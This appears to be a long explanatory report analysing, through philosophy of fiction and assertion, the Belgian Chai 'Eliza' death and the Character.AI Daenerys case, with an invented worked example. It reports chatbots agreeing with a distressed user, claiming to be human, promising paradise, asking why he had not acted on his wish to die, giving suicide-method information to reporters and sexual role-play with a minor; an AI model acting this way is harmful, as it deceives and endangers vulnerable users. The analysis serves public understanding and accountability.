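# Three chatbot deaths and the fictional frame: the Chai, Character.AI and Meta cases

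## How fiction changes what a statement commits a speaker to

Three people died after long or intimate conversations with invented chatbot personas. A Belgian man wrote to "Eliza" on the app Chai (2023), 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III wrote to a Daenerys Targaryen character on Character.AI (2024), and Thongbue "Bue" Wongbandue, 76, set out to meet Meta's "Big sis Billie" (2025). Anyone with thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, call 1813 (Dutch) or 0800 32 123 (French) in Belgium, or call the local emergency number elsewhere.

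A persona is the named character a chatbot presents, usually with its own manner of speaking and some sort of life story. Many people who chat with one know that software writes the replies, and they enjoy the exchange as they would a novel or a game. They rely on a fictional frame, the shared understanding that what is said belongs to a story and that nobody is putting it forward as true. Inside the frame, a character can declare love, claim to be human or promise a meeting without anyone having lied, but outside it the same words are a real declaration, claim or promise.

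The surviving messages in the three cases therefore raise two questions. Which statements did the user take as sincere, as a real claim, feeling or promise he could rely on? And who kept the fiction going, or could have stopped it? Philosophers of language developed most of the tools for answering these questions long before today's chatbots existed.

### Assertion and pretence

To assert something is to present it as true and to answer for it. John Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) gives four rules for assertion. The speaker commits himself to the truth of the statement, must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, must not be saying something already obvious to both parties, and commits himself to believing it. If he breaks one of these rules, the hearer can complain that the statement was false, unfounded, pointless or a lie, respectively.

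Searle applied the rules to two texts. The first was a 1972 *New York Times* report about officials who had rejected one of President Nixon's ideas, and all four rules bound the reporter. The second was the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a young officer potters about a garden near Dublin in April 1916. Murdoch used ordinary words in their ordinary meanings, but none of the four rules bound her, so she made no mistake if no such officer ever lived.

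Searle's explanation was that a novelist pretends to assert. A man who pretends to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service into the White House intends to deceive, but a man who does it in a game of charades does not. The novelist's pretence is of the second kind. Conventions make it possible by lifting the commitments that the words would normally bring, without changing what the words mean. Searle also concluded that no feature of the wording marks a text as fiction, which matters a good deal for chat logs. The same sentence could open a novel or a memoir, and the author's intention determines which it is.

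*Predelli on Fictional Discourse* defends an older rival to the pretence account, on which making fiction is its own kind of speech act, just as asserting is. Searle thought this impossible, because readers would then have to learn a second set of meanings for every word. The disagreement matters little here, because on both views the storyteller does not assert the story.

The audience's role in suspending a speaker's ordinary commitments matters more. Searle wrote of a contract between author and reader, and observed that fiction would look like lying to someone who did not know its conventions. In his theory, the author's intention is enough to make a text fiction, but it does not control how a reader takes the text. Someone who mistakes a novel for a memoir comes away with false beliefs even though the novelist did not lie. Covers, shelves and title pages make such mistakes rare in print.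 A conversation has no such labels, so both parties have to keep in mind that it is fiction, and one can lose track of this partway through without the other noticing.

Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) starts from the audience instead. As Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) explains the theory, to call something fictional is to say that the players of some game are to imagine it. When children agree that the floor is lava, they are to imagine lava and jump accordingly. The things players use are props, objects whose real features settle what the players should imagine. A doll is a prop, and so is a banana that an actor wields as a dagger, even though it wasn't grown for that purpose. Walton also imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story about three bears. Nobody wrote it, but people could still read and enjoy it as a story.

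Walton held that to take part in a game, a player must consider himself subject to its rules. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to chatbots. A child who thinks the floor really is lava is not playing. Walton also allowed for private games, which only one person recognises, so one party to a conversation can be pretending alone. He used the term "quasi-emotions" for feelings such as an audience's fear during a film about snakes when nobody believes there is a snake in the room. People can feel strongly about something they know is made up, so a reader's tears over a chatbot's message do not show that the reader took the message as sincere.

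### What holds inside a story, and what gets out of it

Stories leave almost everything unsaid. Arthur Conan Doyle never told his readers that Sherlock Holmes lacked a third nostril, and they all take it for granted. David Lewis, in "Truth in Fiction" (1978), tried to say why. Roughly, something is true in a story if it holds in those possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. (A second version of his analysis replaces the actual world with the world as the author's community generally believed it to be.)

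A persona's story includes the real world by default, with its streets, postal service and human hearts, except where the story excludes it, so a reader must keep working out which details are true only in the story. In Lewis's worlds, the narrator is telling the truth. A character's claim to be real is therefore true in the story whenever the story presents the character as a real person, but it is not evidence about anything outside the story.

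Fiction can also contain statements that the author means. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake in inventing Dr Watson, but he would have made one if he had sent Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route, because the stories are set in the real London. Searle also read the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, on happy and unhappy families, as a genuine assertion by Tolstoy that is part of the novel but not part of the story. A novel can thus mix statements the author is committed to with statements nobody is committed to, with no typographical sign to separate them.

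In a well-known example, an actor in a scene about a fire sees real flames in the wings and shouts "Fire!" The audience applauds. He adds that he means it and that this fire is real, but his character might have shouted that too. Donald Davidson, in "Communication and Convention" (1984), used a scene of this kind to argue that no conventional sign of sincerity could exist, because every actor, joker and liar would start using it. To show that he is no longer acting, the actor has to do something that could not be part of the play, such as stopping the show and turning up the house lights.

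A line spoken in character, as part of a story, can also reveal something true about the speaker. Suppose a player in a tabletop role-playing game has her character confess to the others that she has felt alone since her father died, and the player's own father died in the spring. The player has also told her friends something true about herself, and they may well notice because they know her. If she had stopped playing to mention the funeral, she would have been speaking out of character, about the real world.

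### Whether anyone asserts a chatbot's lines

In all these examples, the words come from a person, whose intentions determine whether they are fiction. A chatbot persona's lines come from a large language model, a program that generates text by computing which words are likely to come next, based on the conversation so far and any instructions someone has supplied.

The idea of describing this as role-play goes back to Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They proposed it so that people could keep using words such as "believes" and "wants" to describe the part a chatbot plays, without attributing a human mind to the software. They acknowledged that the comparison with an actor is imperfect. A model works with a range of possible characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than one well-defined role fixed in advance. The range narrows as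 the text grows, so the model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor with a script.

The actor in the burning theatre has a self apart from the role and can stop the show. If the role-play account is right, a chatbot's plain statement that it is only software comes out of the same process as the love scene. Both are continuations of the text so far, and a long romance makes the plain statement less likely unless training or instructions push the other way.

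Mallory considers the user's side, and his model is close to Walton's rock with the three bears. He argues that a chatbot's text has no meaning of its own, because nobody intends anything by it, but that it works as a prop in a game in which a character has written to the user. He tests this on ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist (the Chai persona in the Belgian case has the same name). Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program, and after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that it had induced delusional thinking in her. Mallory doubts this. If she had truly believed that a new intelligent being was talking to her, she would presumably have had other worries, such as whether to switch the machine off at night. She behaved like someone typing about private matters who did not want a colleague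 looking over her shoulder.

The argument rests on the difference between belief, which connects with the rest of what a person thinks and does, and imagination, which applies only within the game. Mallory accepts that users can be deluded. Two friends who play with a Ouija board are pretending, but someone who believes its messages come from the dead is not, even though the board behaves the same way in both cases.

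Other philosophers have applied the make-believe account to companion apps. The University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* describes a study according to which people are at ease with chatbots because films, television and books have accustomed them to fictional characters. Voinea and colleagues quote users whose views fit this account, including a woman who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She said that she did not believe in him but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". They add that a chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to its user, so the two build the fiction together. The woman brought in facts from her own life, and the software added that Leo had two other lovers.

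This testimony comes from people who told reporters or researchers that they were pretending, so it cannot establish that other users were pretending too. Voinea and colleagues, who open their article with the Belgian and Setzer cases, accept that some users will confuse the fiction with their lives, and they name children and teenagers among the more vulnerable. They also think that the products invite the confusion. Companion chatbots recall earlier conversations, generate messages about having missed the user, and appear in windows that look almost exactly like the ones people use to text their friends. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and suspect commercial motives. Friend and Goffin report in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* that critics fear users who respond to such systems as real persons are open to emotional dependency and exploitation.

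Make-believe explains how a user can go along with the persona, but not whether anybody has asserted anything when the persona's line is "I'm real". Philosophers disagree about that. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) collects the reasons for saying that chatbots do assert. Some of their output serves to inform people, and arguably has that as its function. The output also seems to come in different modes, such as question, warning, quotation and pretence. Users complain about invented facts when a chatbot presents them as facts, but much less when they have asked for a short story. When challenged, a chatbot will often generate reasons for its claim, or a retraction, much as a human speaker would. The objections are that an asserter must understand its words, be capable of belief and intention, keep track of what the hearer thinks, and be subject to the norms of asserting.

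Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, have developed the last objection furthest. They argue that an entity can make assertions only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models that have had further training for correctness may meet the first requirement. As Williams and Bayne set it out, the second requires that hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the third part with a thermometer that has a feedback button. After enough complaints it cleans and recalibrates itself, so it responds to its reputation, but nobody would say it had been punished. Current chatbots are in the same position, because nothing matters to them. A model that a company has tuned to stay in character rather than to be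 correct would presumably struggle with the first requirement as well.

Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots assert leaves too much unexplained. They propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how assertion develops in humans, and place some chatbots in it. David Schlangen (2025), a linguist at Potsdam, takes a harsher view, concluding that chatbots can produce only "loose talk". He also points out that if assertion requires personhood, one may conclude either that language models do not assert or, if convinced that they do, that they are persons.

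If the software cannot be held responsible for what it says, perhaps someone else can. Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, or with nobody. He compared such speech to a father's request for flour, spoken by the eight-year-old daughter he sends to buy it. Williams and Bayne object that in a typical chatbot conversation nobody obviously plays the father's role. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy leaves a gap, because a speaker owes commitments to the particular person addressed. He thinks we must either deny that these machines speak at all or broaden the notion of responsibility. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak*, argues that models are sensitive to the norms of conversation but bear no responsibility under them, and worries that confusing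 the two makes it easier for developers and deployers to avoid answering for harm.

The messages can be read without settling this dispute. A user can take a statement as sincere even if nothing asserted it, just as a traveller can follow a signpost that the wind has turned. The dispute does bear on the second question, about who maintained the fiction. If no speaker is committed to the persona's lines, the people who arranged for those lines to appear become more important.

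### How to read the messages

The case sections follow a three-step procedure devised for this report. Neither the courts nor the philosophers above have endorsed it.

A chatbot's message can make three kinds of claim. A claim about identity concerns what the speaker is, for example "I'm real". A claim about feeling concerns the speaker's attitudes, such as love or jealousy. A claim about the world concerns what exists or what will happen if the user acts, such as an address or a future together. Each kind leaves different evidence of what the user believed. A user can enjoy a declaration of love for months without deciding whether it is true, but has to decide by next Thursday whether to believe a promise about that day.

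The evidence that the user took the claim as sincere can then be graded by whether he said so, acted on it, or is only inferred to have believed it. A user who types "I believe you" may be speaking in character, so the same words to a relative or a friend are stronger evidence. Actions can also be part of a game. Searle's children who pretend to drive a parked car actually sit in the driver's seat and turn the wheel. An action is good evidence when it would make no sense inside the game alone. Inference from long hours or passionate language is the weakest grade, because quasi-emotions produce both. The public has also seen only the messages that families, journalists and lawyers released, and the others may support a different conclusion.

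The last step is to identify who or what kept the fiction going. This could be the user, the model, the author of the persona's description (who may be an employee or another customer), or the company that runs the service, and more than one may apply to the same message. Listing the model describes the text the software generated and does not imply that it had a purpose.

An invented example shows the steps. Martin opens an app and picks Odile, a beekeeper. Another customer wrote her description, which includes an instruction never to admit to being artificial. Above the text box, outside the persona's own messages, the company displays a notice that all characters are invented. Martin first writes that there is a dragon in his chimney, and the reply is an offer to smoke it out like a hive. After a day without messages, he receives one saying that Odile has missed him. He answers that he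 missed her too, and that week he writes until midnight. Then he asks whether there is a person at the other end, and adds that he is serious. The reply is that of course there is, with the bee stings to prove it. He writes that he is relieved, and tells his sister on the phone that he has made friends with a beekeeper. In a last message, he is promised a jar of honey in Thursday's post. He buys crumpets and swaps his Thursday shift to be home for the postman.

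| Message | Kind of claim | Evidence that he took it as sincere | Who kept the fiction going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odile will smoke out the dragon | World | None | Martin, the model |
| She missed him | Feeling | Only inferred, from his reply and the late nights | Martin, the model, and the company if it designed the app to send such messages |
| She is a person | Identity | He said so, to her and to his sister | The model, the persona's author, the company |
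| Honey will come on Thursday | World | He acted on it | The model |

Buying the crumpets doesn't show that Martin believes the story, since he might buy them to add to the fun. Changing his shift is different, because people don't rearrange their working week around a parcel they know is imaginary. The sister may be convinced that Martin has fallen in love, but his late nights would fit an absorbing game equally well.

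The third message matters most in this example. Martin had stepped out of the story by asking a reality question, an earnest question about whether the persona or its promises are real, and by saying that he was serious. From then on, the two sides no longer shared the understanding that a storyteller isn't committed to the truth of what they say, and the reply about bee stings, which would have been harmless in a game, left him with a false belief. Martin could not have corrected this himself, because all he could do was ask, and he had already done so. The author could have left out the instruction. The company could have overridden it or had its software answer such questions out of character. The company's notice was on the screen throughout, but Martin had still needed to ask.

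## The Belgian case: Eliza on the Chai app, 2023

The Belgian man's death became public on 28 March 2023 through one article, La Libre Belgique's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). The French-language daily had interviewed the man's widow for two hours and read the conversations saved on his computer and phone. It called the couple Pierre and Claire because she wanted to keep their two young children out of the press. Claire would not give the date of his death but said it was recent, so the conversations probably took place in the winter of 2022–23.

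### Six weeks

Pierre was in his thirties and worked as a researcher in the health sector. His employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate. When the results of his last publication disappointed him, he set the thesis aside and began to read thoroughly about climate change. Claire said the first signs of trouble appeared about two years before she spoke to the paper. He drew away from his family and became very religious. He told her that he no longer saw any human solution to global warming, and he placed all his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. During a bad period, long before he discovered the chatbot, she pushed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe anything.

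Then he began writing to Eliza. He told his wife, Claire, that Eliza was a chatbot made by an American start-up and that there was no need to worry. At first she paid little attention. Over the following days he wrote more and more, on his phone and his laptop, until he was talking to Eliza every morning and evening. Claire and her relatives did not learn what the conversations contained until after his death.

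According to La Libre, the conversations began as a reasoned discussion of overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what new technology might do about both. The replies almost always supported his views. Later they became stranger and, in Claire's words, the relationship "switches to a mystical register". La Libre did not date the messages, so readers cannot tell whether this happened in the second week or the sixth.

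Pierre therefore knew that Eliza was software. He told his wife so, out of character, near the start, but nobody has reported a later remark of his on the subject. Even if he kept believing this, he could still have been badly wrong about what the software could do.

### The published messages

La Libre printed the last exchange and a few earlier lines. The same day, it ran *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023), an interview with Mieke De Ketelaere that added a few details. De Ketelaere teaches the ethics of AI at Vlerick Business School and had met the family.

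| Message | Written as | What the public has seen | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| She remembered an earlier discussion | Eliza | De Ketelaere's paraphrase | Identity |
| His wife and children "are dead" | Eliza | The words | World |
| He loved her more than his wife | Eliza | The words | Feeling, though his and not the speaker's |
| She would stay with him forever, as one person, in paradise | Eliza | The words | Feeling and world |
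| He had to separate his mind from his body | Eliza | De Ketelaere's paraphrase | World |
| He would sacrifice himself if she saved the planet | Pierre | Claire's paraphrase | World |
| A Bible verse had been a sign from her | Pierre | The words | World |
| She would hug him | Eliza, at his request | The words | World |

Eliza's claim to remember Pierre is the closest thing in the published record to "I'm real". De Ketelaere called this claim a lie because chatbots do not remember. That may be too strong, since a model can use earlier text that the software feeds back to it. She also noticed remarks such as "Work sucks", which make sense only from somebody with a job. Eliza never had a job, and no published line of Pierre's suggests that he believed it had.

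When Pierre wrote that he worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza replied, "They are dead." His wife, Claire, was close enough to watch him typing, so he could see that this was false. Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023) states that the messages led Pierre to believe his children were dead. La Libre reported the reply but not how he took it. If Pierre and Eliza had been discussing the world after a climate collapse, the reply could even have been a prediction, but the paper did not print what came before it. There is no evidence that he took the reply as sincere.

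Pierre asked the chatbot whether he loved Claire more than Eliza, a question only he could answer, and it replied, "I feel that you love me more than her". His asking suggests he gave some weight to its opinion, though a man absorbed in a romantic game might ask the same thing.

The message about paradise promised company that no software could provide, in this life or after it. It is harder to judge whether he took the promise literally. He had recently become religious, and a believer may hear as a plain statement what others would hear as a figure of speech. In the last exchange he answered yes to a question that assumed the promise was real, so in a way he said he accepted it, but only to Eliza and possibly in character.

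Pierre's offer to sacrifice himself is known only from Claire's summary, and the reply to it is not public. She said he would do it if Eliza agreed to take care of the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence. No chatbot could do that, so for Pierre to mean the offer, he had to think that Eliza had, or spoke for, a power that could. The offer fits what he had told his wife outside the chat, that he saw no human way out of global warming, so Mallory's test points towards belief. The source of the belief is less clear. In her account, Claire spoke of his hopes for AI before she mentioned Eliza, but La Libre's closing lines credit Eliza with convincing him that AI would save the planet.

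The Bible verse is the best evidence. Asked in the last exchange whether he had been suicidal before, Pierre answered that he had been once, "after receiving what I considered a sign from you", and the sign was a verse. Chat apps don't send signals through scripture, so he had evidently found a message from Eliza in a text outside their conversation, and by his own account it had affected him badly. Players do invent omens, but these usually belong to the game and players can set them aside. The words "what I considered" also sound like someone looking back on a belief, perhaps with less confidence than before.

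Then he asked whether she could hug him, and she replied "Certainly". The request does not show that he thought she had a body. People send each other hugs by text every day as a kindness, and he may have wanted only that. Taken literally, though, her reply promised physical contact that a chatbot cannot give.

His death does not raise the grade of any of these. It would count as acting on a claim only if the claim had led him to it, and illness is an obvious alternative explanation.

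### Whether it was ever a story

A fictional frame needs some sort of beginning, such as a title page or the rise of a curtain. Parts of Chai's app supplied one. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), users could pick from avatars such as "your goth friend", "possessive girlfriend" and "rockstar boyfriend", and choosing one of those is rather like choosing a part in a play. Eliza was the app's default, with an ordinary first name and no particular story attached. (People call the habit of reading a mind into software "the ELIZA effect", after Weizenbaum's program.)

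Pierre wrote to Eliza about overpopulation and growth, the subject that had taken over his reading, and he presumably meant what he wrote. He did not bring a fictional story to the conversation either. In the published lines, neither of them proposes a game, sets a scene or steps out of one to comment on it. Nothing marked the change when the conversation turned to paradise.

He may have been playing by himself from some point on, in what Walton would have called a private game. That would fit the lines about love and the hug, but not the verse or his bargain over the planet, because both depend on things he seems to have believed outside the chat.

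Another reading fits more of the evidence. The replies drifted into the language of romance and mysticism while Pierre continued to talk in earnest. The model was continuing text that had grown intimate and religious, and the process keeps no record of whether a conversation is a story. If this reading is right, Pierre did not lose track of a fiction, because the conversation had never been established as one.

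Religion complicates the choice between the two. Someone who prays is not pretending, and does not expect an immediate reply. Pierre, who had turned to God for a way out of the climate crisis, may have written to Eliza partly in the language of prayer. That would explain how he could look for signs from her while knowing that a start-up had made her, but on the published evidence it remains a guess.

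A reader commented under an English translation of a Belgian press report, *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*. The reader imagined two people called Pierre and Eliza having this conversation in real life, then actors performing it on a stage or a player choosing the lines in a video game. The reader thought only the real conversation would be horrifying, and that audiences or players would be much less likely to come to harm. The reader asked why users relate to a chat as though it were the real conversation, and proposed that the screen show two actors, with the user controlling one of them. This design would make clear that the chat was a game, but Pierre had come to talk about global warming, and it might have led him to go elsewhere.

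### Who kept it going

Pierre kept the conversation going by writing every day, and by Claire's account the idea of a sacrifice came from him. La Libre found that Eliza's replies never contradicted him and seemed to push him further into his worries, as if someone had programmed the chatbot to reinforce its user's convictions and moods.

It is uncertain who wrote the Eliza persona that Pierre used, and nobody has published its description. Vice found that a search for "Eliza" on the app brought up the default bot and several user-made bots with different personalities. Anyone could create a persona by writing its first message, listing facts for it to remember and adding a prompt to steer new conversations. De Ketelaere said the available traits included jealous, naive, controlling and loving. If Pierre used the default bot, Chai was responsible for its description, but if he used a user-made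 one, a stranger may have chosen to make it jealous.

The exclamation marks and the complaint about work made De Ketelaere think that a person was amusing himself at Pierre's expense, and she first suspected that developers typed some of the messages themselves. She then joined the developers' online discussions and found that their rules forbade this, though they could import extracts of human conversation to make a bot sound more natural. She still believed there had been human manipulation, and placed the case in "the dark web". The evidence for both claims is thin. Journalists simply downloaded the app, and a model trained on large amounts of human chat will produce complaints about work without anyone inserting them.

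The company, Chai Research, did that training itself, starting with GPT-J, an open-source language model from EleutherAI. One of its methods was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's replies as a reward, so that the model gives more replies of the kind people like. William Beauchamp, a co-founder, told Vice that the company had trained on the "largest conversational dataset in the world" and that the app had 5 million users. He described the product as "this model that they can love".

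His co-founder Thomas Rialan was unusually direct about responsibility. He told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work. Rialan did not concede that this had caused a death, but he confirmed that the company had worked to make the chatbot emotional, which answers much of the question of who maintained the conversation. A model rewarded for pleasing its users will not often tell them they are wrong, which would be consistent with La Libre's observation that the chatbot agreed with its user.

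The company also had a financial reason to prolong chats. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) found that users could send 70 messages a day for free, and that the app repeatedly pressed the newspaper's reporters to subscribe for €14 a month. Nobody has reported whether Pierre subscribed.

Chai could have designed its app differently. It already had a filter for sexually explicit chat, which users could turn off, so it had some way to detect a topic and act on it. De Standaard saw no comparable filter for suicide. Vice pointed out that companies had trained ChatGPT and Google's Bard not to present themselves as beings with emotions. The danger was not new. De Standaard recalled that a journalist had already got Replika, a rival companion app, to advise him to end his life.

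The last exchange shows the effect of having no such safeguard. De Ketelaere said that the chat should have stopped, or warned Pierre, as soon as the word suicide came up, but that it went on "as if nothing had happened". The published lines are worse than that, since they begin with Eliza asking Pierre why he had not acted sooner on his wish to die.

### What Chai changed and what reporters found

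De Standaard, a Dutch-language daily, tested the app at about the time La Libre was preparing its report. Its journalists made a persona called Shirley and pretended to be depressed. After a few cheering replies, the chatbot soon went, within a few lines, from suggesting that the user resign from work to suggesting that they become a criminal, and then to encouraging suicide. The app showed no warning and gave no advice to contact a support service.

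The reporters had steered the conversation a little, for instance by saying that crime sounded good and asking for ideas. Even so, the test shows that the behaviour did not depend on six weeks of intimacy or on anything peculiar to Pierre. The reporters were pretending to despair, but nothing they typed showed this, and the chatbot would presumably have replied the same way to someone who meant it.

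They sent Rialan a screenshot. He replied that the bots "are meant to be friends" and that the company, a very small team, had never intended to hurt anyone. A few days later he sent his own screenshot to show that Chai's bots had been displaying a warning since Monday whenever suicide came up. That Monday was apparently 27 March, the day before La Libre published. Beauchamp told Vice that the team had worked around the clock from the moment it heard of the death. Belga's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reported the founder's statement to La Libre that the team was working to improve the AI's safety, and that users who expressed suicidal thoughts now received a message directing them to prevention services.

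The change was a helpful notice shown beneath dangerous messages, which Beauchamp compared to what Twitter and Instagram do. In the example he sent to Vice, a user asked a bot called Emiko what it thought of suicide. The screen showed a suicide hotline together with the reply "It's pretty bad if you ask me". Chai had added information for a real person at risk, but the bot still answered in character.

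Vice then tested the app and found that it still produced very harmful material, including information on suicide methods, when reporters explicitly asked for help in dying. The article's opening says this took "very little prompting", which suggests a more spontaneous failure than the explicit prompting described later. The new notice had not stopped the model from giving the same kind of answer as before. It is unclear whether a notice would have made a difference to Pierre, who knew that Eliza was a chatbot.

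### Reactions in Belgium

Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, had spoken with the family the week before the story came out. He called the death a grave precedent and wanted people to identify where responsibility lay. He said that publishers of content could not use an algorithm as an excuse to avoid their own responsibility. The Brussels Times reported that he had set up a working group to propose changes to the European Union's draft AI Act.

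De Ketelaere wanted chatbots moved from the draft's category of acceptable risk to "high risk" or "unacceptable". She also compared chatbots with new medicines, which companies must test for side effects before they can sell them.

Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, told Le Soir that the case showed an extremely strong emotional dependence that had led a father to suicide, and that the conversations revealed how little protection the app offered. The excerpts and the press tests both show missing safeguards, but the excerpts cannot show that dependence on Eliza caused the death. Claire believed it did, as did a psychiatrist whom the father had consulted from time to time.

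### Doubts about the reporting

La Libre saw the conversations and other outlets repeated its reporting, so their articles are not independent evidence. Later accounts also made stronger claims. La Libre wrote that Pierre "personified" Eliza more and more. Euronews wrote that he came to see her as a sentient being and could no longer tell the difference between AI and human interaction. La Libre concluded that Eliza had done nothing to prevent the death. AI Incident Database's *Incident 505*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes a chatbot that encouraged him to die to improve the health of the planet. That may be a fair reading of the conversation, but nobody has published the reply to Pierre's offer, so readers cannot check it.

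Some early reports also named the wrong software. The catalogue's Japanese page, *インシデント 505*, preserves the French opening of La Libre's article, which describes a chatbot using "la technologie de ChatGPT". The interview with De Ketelaere, published the same day, correctly named GPT-J. The Brussels Times ran the headline "Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT" and on 29 March corrected its statement that OpenAI had developed the technology. The error persisted in another incident monitor, where OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) names GPT-J in its summary but calls the system "ChatGPT-based" in its explanation. The confusion matters because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid the emotional manner that Chai had cultivated.

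English readers face a further difficulty because the full text in the incident database is a machine translation. The headline matches the French, in which Claire says that her husband "serait toujours là" (would still be here). Pronouns are less reliable. The machine version of De Standaard's article has Pierre offering to sacrifice "herself", while the reader's translation has "himself". Belga's "heaven" and Vice's "paradise" both translate the French *paradis*. La Libre presented the last exchange as word for word but did not mention whether Pierre and Eliza had written in French. An interpretation based on a small phrase such as "what I considered" should therefore carry less weight than one based on the mention of the Bible verse.

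The most serious doubts came from another journalist, Tim Verheyden, who covers technology and society for VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, Verheyden (2023) explained why VRT had not run the story. VRT and the magazine Knack had both known of the case for weeks. Before a planned interview with the widow, VRT sent questions to the family's intermediary, an AI expert, evidently De Ketelaere. It asked about the company and whether Pierre had earlier psychological problems, a possible psychosis or medication that might have affected him. The intermediary called the questions intrusive and sensational. VRT was told that the goal mattered, which was a debate on how to prevent such deaths. VRT got no answers to some of its questions and was soon no longer welcome.

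Verheyden complained that people were pushing a slightly too simple story. La Libre had published a very small part of six weeks of conversation, and he thought the excerpt showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped Pierre. That was too generous to the chatbot, given the question that opened the last exchange. But he was right that the excerpt was selective. Claire wanted to warn others, the intermediary wanted regulation, and newspapers print startling lines. The unreleased part could contain weeks of dull or sensible replies, or a message in which Pierre asked whether any of this was real.

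The person who posted Verheyden's article in English asked how long before his death Pierre received the messages that seemed to encourage him, since a gap of hours would suggest a closer link than a gap of weeks. La Libre printed the last exchange without a date or time.

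## The Florida case: a teenager and a Daenerys character on Character.AI, 2024

Nobody can show that Pierre's conversations with Eliza began as a story, but Sewell Setzer III's did. Sewell, a schoolboy in Orlando, Florida, picked a character from a television series, gave himself a name to match and wrote scenes with it. He started using the app Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday, and died by suicide on 28 February 2024. (A court order of May 2025 puts his last messages in 2025. This is a misprint, since the sentence before it has his parents taking away his phone on 23 February 2024.)

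After his death, his mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, reset the password of his cloud account, recovered some of his chats, and found a journal in his bedroom. She quoted from both in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (Garcia, 2024), her lawsuit against the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google. A year later, *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), in The New York Times Magazine, included more of the chats and the journal. The parties settled before her allegations went to trial.

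### Ten months

Sewell split his time between his father's house and his mother and stepfather's. His parents limited his screen time and knew his phone's passcode, but they had never heard of this kind of chatbot. In the spring of 2023 he tried several characters. Barron reports that when the school year ended, he settled on Daenerys Targaryen, a princess from *Game of Thrones* who grows up in exile, and called her Dany. Garcia told CBS News that Sewell had talked with several chatbots but had a romantic relationship with one.

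He wrote to Dany almost every day. Many of the messages were sexual, although Garcia alleges he had mentioned his age in his chats. That summer he told Dany he was falling in love with her, and he gave up basketball. At the end of August he fell asleep in class after a long session the day before, and the school gave him his first demerit. On a beach holiday in September he stayed in the hotel room to write to her. By late 2023 he was paying $9.99 a month for the app's premium tier with a card his parents had given him for the school vending machines.

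His parents searched his phone and found only TikTok videos. They sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December, did not know that he used Character.AI, and recommended less social media. On 23 February 2024 he got into trouble for talking back to a teacher, and his parents took away his phone, intending to keep it until the end of the school year. Garcia learned later that he had tried to open the app on her Kindle and her work computer. On 28 February he found the phone and wrote to Dany shortly before he died.

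The sequence shows how attached he was to Dany but not what he thought she was, since people can be devoted to a character they know is fictional.

### How the app set the scene

Anyone could make a character on Character.AI by filling in a name, a picture, a one-line summary, a short description, a greeting and a longer "definition", which usually contained sample dialogue. The greeting was the character's first message in a chat, and the company's language model generated all its later messages. According to The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025), users made some of the characters and the company made others.

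Nobody has publicly named the author of the Dany character that Sewell used. Sewell may have written some character descriptions himself, possibly including Dany's. Garcia's lawyers said in a September 2025 brief that he "created characters" that went on to produce harmful messages, but did not specify which ones. The brief is among the exhibits to Garcia (2025), *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, her statement to a US Senate subcommittee.

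The character's description may have had little effect on its behaviour. In June 2024, Garcia's lawyers made a character whose description ruled out any kissing or romance, and the model broke the rule within a few exchanges. They made another that was supposed never to tell stories, and it told one as soon as they asked. The lawyers were looking for faults, but the results suggest that the company's training shaped a character's behaviour more than its author's description did.

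The user could also play a character. Sewell wrote as Aegon, Jaeden and Daenero, names in the style of Dany's family. In a passage reproduced by The Dispatch, Dany has been worried because she hasn't seen her little brother all morning, and Sewell, as Aegon, answers, "I was just in the training yard". Sewell lived in a Florida subdivision and had no training yard, but nobody could reasonably call the line a lie or think he believed it.

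Both sides also described actions, as players do in text-based role-playing games. When Sewell greeted the character Rhaenyra Targaryen as his aunt, the reply included the narration "The queen smiled lovingly and pulled him into her arms". He answered with a smile and a hug of his own. Later in the same scene, which became sexual, the narration switched from "him" to "you" when she "laughed and looked at you". The change shifted the narration from Jaeden towards Sewell himself.

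Like other users, Sewell could edit a character's replies, and the app then showed the word "edited" underneath. Garcia found this label on some of his chats and cannot tell what the original replies were.

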